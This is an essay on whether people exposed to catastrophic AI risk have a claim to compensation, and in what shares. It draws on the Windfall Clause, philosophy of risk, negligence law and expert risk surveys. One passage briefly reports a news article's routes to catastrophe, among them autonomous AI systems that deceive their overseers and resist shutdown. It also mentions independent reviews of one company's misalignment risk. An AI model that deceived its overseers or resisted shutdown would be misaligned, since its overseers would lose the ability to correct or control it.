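# Who Is Owed Compensation for AI Risk, and in What Shares

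## The claim, the claimants and the money

The companies that build advanced AI expose nearly everyone alive to some chance of catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. The profits, if they come, will go to a much smaller group. A small body of work in ethics and AI governance is about whether the people who carry the risk have a claim on some of those profits. A claim here is a moral or legal entitlement to payment that somebody else has a duty to meet, so a voluntary gift from a company doesn't count.

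In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume, for the sake of analysis, that this century brings superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed humans in general intellectual ability. Building such machines would carry some risk to human survival, and the risk would fall on people who had neither joined the project nor agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she shares the risk, fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

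They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers acting for the public good should consider arranging compensation for anyone put at risk by someone else's activities, whether or not the harm follows. They say the principle has most force where nobody could pay in full afterwards, for example because the victim is dead or because whoever caused the harm lacks the money or insurance.

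### Paying before and paying after

Courts mostly award compensation after the event, which goes only to people who suffered harm. Compensation before the event goes to everyone exposed to the risk. For ordinary risks the two can cost the same. Suppose a factory gives each of 1,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss. Paying afterwards costs $1 million on average, all of it to those who suffer the loss. Paying in advance also costs $1 million, but each neighbour gets only $1,000, so anyone who suffers the loss is left $999,000 short.

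An AI catastrophe breaks this equivalence, because the losses arrive together. At $1 million for each of some 8.3 billion people, the bill would come to about seventy times the world's yearly output. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay it and nobody to collect. So if the girl has a claim that is worth anything against the worst outcomes, she has it before the event. (Philosophers disagree about why a risk that never turns into harm should wrong her at all.)

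The form of payment that Bostrom and colleagues have in mind is odd, though. The girl gets her portion "if things turn out well", so she would be paid in the futures where AI did not kill her and get nothing in the futures where it did, which is the reverse of life insurance. Such a claim can still be worth having, and a government or company could give it to her today. But if she dies at sixteen in a pandemic that someone designed with AI, she will have received only a promise in return for the risk.

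The three also warn in a footnote that the principle, applied carelessly, could inhibit risk-taking that society wants, including many kinds of experiment and innovation. Accounting for only the harms or only the benefits to outsiders can produce worse incentives than ignoring both. Suppose a project earns its developer 5, imposes expected harm of 10 on outsiders and gives other outsiders benefits worth 30, for a net gain of 25. If the developer is charged for the harm but not credited for the benefits, it faces a loss of 5 and drops the project. If it is neither charged nor credited, it goes ahead.

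### What the principle leaves open

Bostrom and colleagues count as claimants "at least" all humans alive when the dangerous transition occurs. Later, in their list of policy aims, they widen the group to anyone who "could be negatively affected", which might include people not yet born.

They are vaguer about amounts. The girl should get a "commensurate" portion, everyone exposed should get a "reasonable degree" of compensation, and in the summary the amount is "some share". These are different standards, since even one dollar is some share. The vagueness follows from their method, which is to ask in what direction superintelligence should push policy, whatever values a policymaker starts from. This method can show that the girl should get more than she otherwise would, but not how much she should get or whether her neighbour should get the same.

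Enough economic growth might make the question of shares moot. They calculate that if world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. They defend that income as cheap generosity, separately from compensation. Few people would fight over shares if they were that large, but 5% of today's output is only about $700 a person, which people would fight over.

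### How large is the risk?

A person's exposure is the probability that they suffer a given harm from AI. Their vulnerability is how badly they would fare if that harm occurred, given their means of protection and recovery. The distinction matters a great deal in a cyberattack that shuts hospitals for a month, but hardly at all in an extinction. People fear both kinds of event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes several routes to catastrophe: people using AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI improving AI faster than anyone can follow.

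Nobody has measured the exposure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed, and Fortune (2026) quotes his personal estimate of the risk as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Axios lists this alongside estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which is a broader category than extinction and might leave survivors to compensate.

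METR, which evaluates AI models independently, reached a judgement that sounds much calmer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of any safeguards. The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In November, with far more access to company data, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,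 2026).

None of this contradicts Hubinger, because METR judged models that existed in July, while Hubinger was guessing about everything that might exist by 2036. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. So a claim for compensation in late 2026 rests mostly on where development is heading and hardly at all on the chatbots people now use.

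People disagree mainly about that future. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that many serious researchers put the figure far lower than Hubinger does, and some people think the danger is negligible. If they are right, the girl's claim may be too small to be worth pursuing. The article also cautions that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements. That is true, but anyone who wants to pay for a risk in proportion to its size still has to choose a number.

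### Where the money might come from

A windfall, in this literature, means extremely large profits that only a transformative advance in AI could produce. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise part of any windfall to humanity before any of them has a serious prospect of earning one. Firms would sign voluntarily, and the promise would then be binding. The amount due depends on the firm's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total output. The rates work like income tax rates, each applying only to the profit within its bracket. The dollar figures below assume world output of about $120 trillion, roughly its level in 2026.

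| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars, at 2026 output | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In a longer report, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) work through a case in which a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit, or about $49 for the year for each of the ten billion or so people who may then be alive.

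A firm might sign because the promise is cheap while the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that the legality of a corporate gift under American law depends on its expected cost when the directors commit to it, so directors could lawfully sign.

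They also consider the objection that governments should simply tax the windfall. They concede that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs only the consent of individual firms and that its money can go to other countries. They worry more that firms might avoid paying, through accounting tricks or by simply refusing.

The clause has a different weakness as compensation for risk, because payments depend on profit, which is a poor measure of danger. A very profitable company pays in full however careful it is, and a reckless one owes nothing if it never makes money. O'Keefe and colleagues did not design the clause mainly to compensate people for risk. They call the payment a donation and justify it chiefly on grounds of unemployment, inequality and social stability. They mention in their conclusion that humanity will have "borne the risk". They leave the distribution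 of the money for later work.

Public ownership could produce money sooner, since shares have a price long before a company earns a windfall. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. President Trump had said in June that the government was interested in such stakes and might share the proceeds with the American public, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that state ownership would bring government and AI companies dangerously close.

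Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the company's initial valuation at $1.5 trillion. If a fund could sell a five percent stake at that valuation, it would raise $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. Divided among everyone in the world, that would be about $9 each.

Taxes are the remaining source. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax to build a public fund that would pay dividends and provide money for housing. But as O'Keefe and colleagues note, taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that levies them. The girl's government has no leading AI company to tax.

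### Five claimants

An eight-year-old girl who has never used an AI system, and has never been asked her opinion of one, has perhaps seventy years of life to lose.

The next claimant is a 75-year-old American who pays for a monthly AI subscription and likes it. In an extinction, this subscriber would lose fewer years of life than the girl would. The subscriber also already benefits from AI and votes in a developer state, one of the countries where companies build the leading systems and governments regulate them.

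An engineer who stays at an AI company and holds shares in it faces the same risk of extinction, but is also helping to build the technology and would grow rich if all went well. Engineers can turn down that arrangement by leaving, as Coxon did at Anthropic two months before any of the equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Another claimant is a person whom an AI system has already injured. This claimant needs only proof of what happened and someone to hold responsible, not a theory of risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits of a related kind, against AI companies over loss of control of their systems.

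The last claimant is a child who would be born in 2060. If the dangerous transition comes before then, the child falls outside the minimum group that Bostrom and colleagues name, yet will either live with the consequences or never be born.

The date of payment alone can change who benefits. If the $488 billion were paid in 2060, the girl would be 42 and could collect. The subscriber, who would be 109, would almost certainly have died unpaid after bearing the risk until death. The child, born that year, could collect immediately.

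Anyone with a fund to distribute among these five would have to work through roughly the following steps:

1. Decide whether exposure alone gives someone a claim, or whether only harm does.
2. Find out how far exposure and vulnerability differ from person to person, and put a figure on each claim.
3. Decide whether the duty to pay extends to foreigners and to people not yet born.
4. Decide who holds the claim: the individual, a state or a community.
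5. Decide whether to reduce it for users, employees and investors who accepted the risk, and whether to subtract the value of what a claimant has gained from AI (lawyers call this set-off).
6. Decide whether to enlarge it for people without a voice, meaning a real opportunity to influence whether and how companies develop AI.
7. Settle whether people already injured come ahead of people only at risk.
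8. Choose a division rule, a formula that turns unequal claims and a limited fund into shares.

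## Whether exposure alone gives someone a claim

Suppose it is 2060 and the catastrophe never came. The girl is now a healthy 42-year-old woman. When she was a child, AI companies exposed her to, say, a 10% chance of death, and she never found out. Did they owe her anything?

Philosophers call this a pure risk, one that somebody imposed but that never turned into harm. Many also stipulate that the person at risk doesn't know about it, to separate the danger from the worry it causes. The girl fits that description, but the 75-year-old subscriber doesn't quite fit it, because the subscriber has read about extinction in the news.

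Whether the girl is owed compensation depends partly on whether a pure risk counts as a harm. Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that many people believe a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those he has harmed as well as wronged. On that view, she has a claim only if the danger itself harmed her.

### Whether a risk is a harm

In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that risk is itself a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want, so anyone who inflicts such a risk makes them worse off, even if the feared outcome never happens. On this view, the girl has a claim in 2060 simply for having been in danger.

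Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, doubts that this sort of preference matters by itself. Suppose a man hopes for snow so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes. Getting the snow he wanted did him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Likewise, most people want to avoid danger only because they want to avoid injury or death, so if neither comes, they have lost nothing. Bowen allows that somebody might hate being at risk for its own sake. But then the danger would harm that person and not a neighbour with ordinary preferences, which seems strange when both faced the same danger.

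Another of Bowen's arguments applies to any theory that treats risk as a harm. One person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, another faces a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. If the harm of the shock is 100 and the risk adds harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 150 and the second 125, so the first should get more compensation for an identical shock. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, leaving both at 100. Bowen replies that the shock itself would then have made the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75, which is just as odd. If an AI-designed disease left two people with the same lung damage, few of us would want to pay one of them more because the outbreak had been more likely in her city.

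Rowe asks how a probability could affect anybody. Someone aims a revolver at a man on a park bench and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, when the only round is a blank. The one-in-six chance of death existed only in the shooter's mind, and someone else's belief can't set back the man's interests. Rowe thinks objective chances don't explain the harm either. Suppose a lottery machine with twenty balls will fire a gun at the man if ball 13 comes up, and a perfect predictor knows that it won't. A guardian of the man's interests who had heard the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so it is hard to see how the risk was harming him.

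In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that if anyone could rule out ball 13 with certainty, the objective chance was zero and the man was never at risk. Stefánsson takes an objective chance to be the best judgement anyone could possibly make given all the relevant facts. Such a chance exists outside the mind and can interfere with a person's interest in safety whether or not the person knows about it, much as a dangerously hot day can.

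This reply does little to support the girl's claim. If a perfect predictor could have foreseen in 2026 that AI wouldn't kill her, then by Stefánsson's definition she was never at risk and has nothing to claim for. Writers on the ethics of risk more often understand objective chances as frequencies, but there is no sample of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate one. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that clear cases of known probability mostly involve dice and coins. For AI there are only estimates like Hubinger's, which are degrees of belief, and Rowe thinks degrees of belief can't harm anyone.

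Other defenders of the harm view have looked for something besides preferences that a risk could damage. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, suggests a person's range of safe options. A trap hidden on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who never tries. An extinction risk makes all of a person's options unsafe, so on this view it might be a very serious harm. Bowen objects that the view leaves out people who can't yet make autonomous choices, or no longer can. A baby would have no claim while the rest of the family did, although extinction would kill them all.

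Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that some risks harm people by setting back their interest in dignity. Her argument covers people who raise the chance of a harm because they want it to happen, and who act without the victim's consent. By this argument, if a terrorist released an AI-designed virus that failed to spread, everyone he had hoped to infect would have a claim against him. The argument doesn't cover a company that hopes to cure cancer and would be appalled to kill anyone. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but she leaves open which ones do. Bowen objects that exposing people to risk is disrespectful because it breaches a duty to them, so the disrespect can't be the source of the duty.

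The least controversial position is that risk sometimes does harm through its effects. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, accepts this, giving psychological distress as an example, but finds that it explains only a narrow range of cases. It would cover a subscriber who lost sleep over Coxon's warning, but not the girl. Fear is a real loss and may well deserve payment. But if companies had to pay only for fear, they could owe less by keeping the danger secret.

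So the harm view has some problems. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, still defends a version based on desires, but describes it as widely unpopular and says the opposite view is dominant. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry holds, in Placani's summary, that a risk may be a wrong but can't be a harm. The girl would then have a grievance, but it would still be unclear whether a grievance is enough for payment.

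### What a court would require

Exposure alone isn't enough for a claim in negligence. Adar and Perry (2022) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that a claimant must show that the defendant had a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused actual damage. A railway negligently exposed one of its pipe fitters, Michael Buckley, to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court refused him damages for both his fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. In 2008 Oregon's highest court dismissed a smoker's negligence claim against Philip Morris, holding that a threat of future illness was not a loss.

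The girl would fare no better, whether she sued in 2026 or in 2060. The person already injured by an AI system can at least meet this requirement. The subscriber might sue over emotional distress, but American courts commonly require that the defendant put the claimant in physical danger, and some also require a physical injury.

Adar and Perry want to abolish the damage requirement and let people sue over a foreseeable, unreasonable risk itself. They argue that the requirement conflicts with the rest of negligence law, since someone who acts carelessly has already breached the duty to take care. They also think that carelessness wrongs the person it endangers even if no injury follows, and that waiting for an injury makes little sense if the aim is to prevent one. Under their proposal, claimants could seek an injunction or damages based on the size of the risk.

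The argument about prevention is especially strong for extinction, because no court would be left to rule against a company afterward, so the prospect of a judgment would not deter it. But the proposal would help the girl only if the companies had acted unreasonably. If a careful company still left her with a 1% chance of death, and a court thought the benefits justified that risk, she would get nothing.

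Others doubt that the law should or could recognize a claim based on exposure alone. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if liability requires harm, then merely raising someone's statistical chance of death should be neither a tort nor a crime. The legal scholar Glen Robinson had proposed damages set by the value of the risk, and thought courts could introduce them gradually from existing principles. Vincent (2004), in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, argues that those principles don't support such damages, so introducing them would take comprehensive reform.

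### Paying before anyone is hurt

The philosopher David McCarthy holds that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, and that whoever infringes a right generally owes compensation to the person who holds it. On this view, someone exposed to a risk can be owed compensation even if the harm never occurs. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this theory against its legal critics, partly by using a case of McCarthy's that they call Incurable Cancer.

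Suppose scientists running an experiment in a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation. This slightly raises her chance of getting an incurable, fatal cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If a court waits to find out, and she does have it, no sum is likely to make up for her death. But the added risk was small, and Jones might have accepted it beforehand for a price, so the scientists can compensate her for that risk now.

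McCarthy describes more than one way to compensate Jones for a risk. The person imposing it can pay Jones its expected cost, just as the factory's neighbours would each get $1,000, or can guarantee full compensation if the harm occurs. Someone who has that guarantee and escapes the harm has still been compensated for the risk, because the guarantee left her prospects as good as they were before. In practice, such a guarantee looks just like ordinary negligence law.

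A solvent AI company could give the girl such a guarantee against losing her savings in a cyberattack. If her savings were intact in 2060, it would owe her nothing more. A guarantee against extinction would be worthless, like any other payment after the event. The only remaining option for that risk is the direct payment, which she would keep if the catastrophe never came.

Handfield and Pisciotta propose their own scheme, in which people pay for every risk they impose but only the injured collect. In their example, each of ten drivers imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is therefore liable for nine contributions of $10, and an injured driver receives the full $200. AI companies could fund a similar pool for fraud victims or patients whom a faulty system misdiagnosed, but the girl would get nothing from it unless she got hurt.

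Compensation would not necessarily require going to court. Ferretti's *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* proposes an administrative levy that polluters would pay in advance to benefit everyone whose health the pollution endangers. Ferretti grants that the risk itself may not have lowered anyone's welfare, but the payment is meant to improve prospects that the risk has made worse. The girl could benefit from a similar levy on AI companies without having to prove that any of them had injured her.

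Jones's risk was small enough that she might have accepted it for money. AI is a harder case in this respect, because many people would refuse a 10% chance of death at any price. If the girl is one of them, she wouldn't have agreed to any direct payment, so a payment would only partly compensate her for something the companies shouldn't have done.

### Which risks require payment

A right against every risk would make ordinary life impossible, or at least very expensive, because anyone who drives a car endangers somebody. One could limit the right to risks above a certain probability, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to set that threshold.

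In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered letting people impose risks if they compensated either those who got hurt or everyone exposed. Everyone exposed could then pool their payments to compensate those who got hurt. Nozick also noticed that people may dread an injury even when they know they will be fully compensated. Under his best-known principle of compensation, a community that protects itself by banning someone's risky activity must compensate that person for the disadvantage, as when an epileptic may not drive. This probably wouldn't help an AI company facing a ban, since Nozick had in mind ordinary activities that most other people remain free to do.

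Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic might qualify, because most people who bear its dangers also use the roads. Advanced AI might qualify for the subscriber but not for the girl, who bears the danger and so far benefits little from the technology. A share of the profits could help make the arrangement fair to her. If the companies never offered her one, they would have violated her right for years, even though she reached 2060 unhurt.

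The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that liability should depend on whether the people involved endanger one another equally. Two pilots sharing airspace do, but a farmer below poses no comparable danger to them, so Fletcher would make a pilot who crashed on the farmer pay even without negligence. Rival AI companies endanger each other's staff about equally, whereas the girl poses no comparable danger to any of them. But Fletcher's theory was about compensation for injuries. It would give her a claim in 2060 only if someone extended it to risk without injury, perhaps by charging the companies for the difference between the risk they imposed on her and the risk she imposed on them.

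### Whether advance payment settles the debt

Suppose the companies do pay everyone in advance, and an AI system then blinds the girl. Have they already paid her?

Some contractualists have trouble denying that exposure alone gives someone a claim. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so a million small conveniences don't together outweigh one death. When an activity is risky, many contractualists judge each person's objection by her prospects beforehand, so a tiny chance of injury is a weak objection to something as useful as air travel.

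Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, tests this approach on Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Jeb is one of ten million people living under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. He is hit and loses his left arm, an injury that would take $500,000 to compensate. One scheme pays that sum to each victim. Another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and gives Jeb nothing more after his injury. Before anyone is hurt, both schemes are worth 50 cents per person in expectation, so contractualists who look only at prospects have no reason to prefer the one that helps Jeb. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, a risk-neutral person will choose it over compensation for victims. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, just after he has lost his arm, that he has already been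 paid.

The obvious replies don't help much. Jeb may be averse to risk, or afraid of ending up uncompensated, but a somewhat larger payment in advance would make up for that too. Perhaps others have a duty to help him anyway. If they owe him only a ride to hospital, the callousness remains. If they owe him $500,000, then even contractualists who look at the eventual victim could permit air travel, and judging by prospects loses its main attraction, that it permits more of ordinary life. A flat dollar for everyone has the same expected value as the appealing compromise of paying everyone 50 cents and also paying victims $500,000.

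Endörfer would rather judge an activity by the burden on whoever will foreseeably get hurt. That person must receive something close to full compensation, or the activity should stop. Money can't compensate for death, so an activity that is nearly certain to kill someone should normally stop too, unless stopping it would lead to more deaths. Ambulances may run red lights, for example, because more people would die if they had to wait. Some acts aren't allowed even if the victims are compensated, such as shooting strangers in the leg.

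For the blinded girl this is persuasive, and the companies would still owe her for her sight. But the theory fits extinction badly. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it. If 8.3 billion people each faced a separate 10% chance of death, about 830 million of them would almost certainly die, and the activity would have to stop. A 10% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths but a 90% chance that nobody dies. It therefore falls below Endörfer's threshold, so even contractualists who focus on victims might discount the objection by its probability. This implies that a gamble is easier to justify if everyone would die together, which is hard to believe.

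### What each ground does to the shares

In a hypothetical case, we have $900 to divide among the girl, the subscriber and the engineer, who all face the same chance of extinction. Only the subscriber is afraid. The girl has the most years to lose, but we set that aside for now.

If the $900 is divided by probability of harm, each of them gets $300. If it is divided by fear, the subscriber gets all of it. If it is divided by non-reciprocity, the engineer, who helps create the risk, may get nothing, leaving $450 each for the other two. If it is divided by lack of consent, the engineer's share falls because the engineer chose the job, and the subscriber's might fall a little too. (Whether anyone can consent on behalf of a whole population is a separate question.) If only actual damage counts, all three get nothing and the $900 goes to the person whom an AI system has injured.

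If a fund paid by fear when it should have paid by probability, the girl's $300 would go to someone who worries because they follow the news. A fund could also go wrong by combining grounds for payment. Someone could reasonably receive money for both distress and the chance of death, because these are different things. But if the girl got $300 because the companies infringed her right against a 10% risk, and another $300 because she would have preferred not to face that risk, she would be paid twice for the same risk.

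Her strongest case in 2060 rests on McCarthy's right or Hansson's, because neither requires that she suffered harm or knew about the danger. McCarthy's is the clearer guide to how much compensation she is owed. The table lists these and the competing grounds.

| Ground | Who has a claim | What its size should follow | Has the girl a claim in 2060, unhurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted risk is a harm | Everyone exposed who would prefer not to be | Probability and severity of the harm | Yes |
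| Risk removes safe options | Exposed people who can make autonomous choices | Number and value of the options lost | Probably |
| Risk injures dignity | People whom someone tried to harm without their consent | Lack of consent and degree of disrespect | Only if carelessness counts too |
| Risk causes fear | People who know of the danger and suffer for it | Severity and length of the distress | No |
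| Right against imposed risk | Everyone on whom others impose the risk | Probability multiplied by the size of the loss | Yes |
| Exposure outside a fair system | People who bear the risk without a fair return | Whatever would make the system fair to them | Yes |
| Non-reciprocal risk | People injured by a risk greater than any they impose in return | The injury or, for pure risk, the difference between the two risks | Only if the theory extends to pure risk |
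| Unreasonable risk, without a damage requirement | Everyone whom the defendant carelessly endangers | Size of the risk | Only if the companies acted unreasonably |
| Actual damage | People who have suffered an injury | The loss itself | No |

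## Whether some people are more exposed than others

Everyone faces the same chance of extinction, but few other disasters threaten people so equally. A pandemic or a war kills some people and not others, depending largely on where they live. Dividing compensation by exposure therefore requires knowing how much of the danger from AI is extinction and how much is something else.

### Extinction

In an extinction everyone dies, whatever their income or nationality. A good hospital or a competent government might delay some people's deaths, but would make little other difference.

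Exposure still isn't perfectly equal, because some people will die of other causes first. A 75-year-old American has more than a one-in-three chance of dying within ten years anyway. If a 10% extinction risk were spread evenly over those ten years, that person's chance of dying in the extinction would be about 8%.

Age matters much more for the size of the loss. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, uses a standard table in which a death at 20 costs about 69 years of life and a death at 80 about 13. By this measure the younger death weighs 5.3 times as much, though Madden adds that this implies nothing about whose life is worth more. If the girl has seventy years left and the subscriber has twelve, extinction would cost her almost six times as many years. (The subscriber may also have more to gain from AI soon, if it produces new medicines in time.)

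### Disasters that leave survivors

If someone used AI to design a virus and then released it, the number of deaths in each country would depend on how soon doctors noticed the outbreak, whether officials could trace contacts and enforce quarantines, and how much medicine was in storage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list all of these in the *International AI Safety Report* among the measures that help a society absorb an attack and recover from it. For cyberattacks, their list includes isolating infected networks and restoring systems from offline backups. They find little evidence on how well these measures would work against AI, and take their examples from older kinds of disaster.

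Poor countries often have fewer resources to withstand and recover from attacks. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) suggest indicators for comparing countries. These include population health, crowding and health system capacity for biological attacks, and reliance on digital services for cyberattacks. For both, they include national income per head, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, and whether the government can collect taxes and control its territory. But they tried the framework only on Australia, and without scores for other countries they found it hard to judge whether Australia was resilient enough.

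Covid is a rough analogue, though a designed virus could behave very differently. Covid reached most of the world within months. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* pools results from 79 countries on excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic. There were about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 133 in lower-middle-income countries. The rates in middle-income countries were therefore nearly twice the rate in high-income ones. These estimates are imprecise, and the range for lower-middle-income countries (75 to 192) overlaps with the range for high-income countries (53 to 98).

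Covid mostly killed old people, and poorer countries tend to have younger populations, so the raw figures probably understate how much worse a patient of a given age fared in a poor country. Madden adjusts for age in 32 countries and finds that excess mortality tended to be lower in countries with higher GDP per head, with a rank correlation of −0.69. (A value of −1 would mean that every richer country did better than every poorer one.) The sample includes only countries with suitable data, and Madden warns that it isn't representative.

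The pandemic also shows that people can be more exposed to a risk but less vulnerable to it. *Global trends in COVID-19 incidence and case fatality rates (2019–2023)* found that high-income countries had more infections, but a larger share of cases were fatal in low-income countries. A likely reason is that people in rich countries travelled more, so the virus reached them sooner, but they also got better care. Some of the difference may come from testing, since a country that misses mild cases will record fewer infections and a higher fatality rate.

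A designed virus might not follow this pattern. If it killed nearly everyone it infected, whatever the treatment, hospitals would matter less and the gap between countries would shrink.

### Concentration of power

A small group that controlled very capable AI could do lasting damage without killing anyone. Rulers and employers currently need other people's labour, custom and consent, so ordinary people have some leverage because they can strike, shop elsewhere or vote. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that this leverage may weaken as AI replaces human work.

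The engineer's shares would give some protection, at least if the company succeeded. The subscriber has a vote in a developer state. The girl would have little except her labour, which might no longer be worth much. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a worst case in which people who are already marginal become "functionally irrelevant to global systems". In its best case, AI gives everyone access to knowledge and essential services, and where a person lives stops mattering.

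Poorer countries may start at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's effect on economic growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. AI could also close off a familiar route out of poverty, because a company that can automate its call centre at home has less reason to move it abroad. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the UN's scientific panel on AI counted 118 countries, most in the Global South, that take no active part in the main discussions of AI governance.

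People in democracies may have more to lose, since the subscriber has a vote and a person living under a dictator doesn't. But if the new arrangement were permanent, the person under the dictator would lose any chance of ever getting a vote, and so would the child born in 2060. The view that concentrated power hurts the powerless most is more convincing for income and physical safety than for political freedom.

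### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues published the most detailed survey of these dangers in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, but each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

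For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

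Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe under business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
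| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The 21.5% estimate covers catastrophes far smaller than the extinction to which Hubinger gave a 10% chance. Its threshold of a million deaths is about one person in 8,300. If a catastrophe killed exactly that many people at random, a 21.5% chance of it would give each of us about a one-in-39,000 chance of dying. Covid passed this threshold, with nearly 16 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. The financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still, at less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues note that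 forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Adding the 24 percentages would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon fits at least two of them) and one disaster could cause several of the harms.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. However, the answers are a year old, and AI changes quickly.

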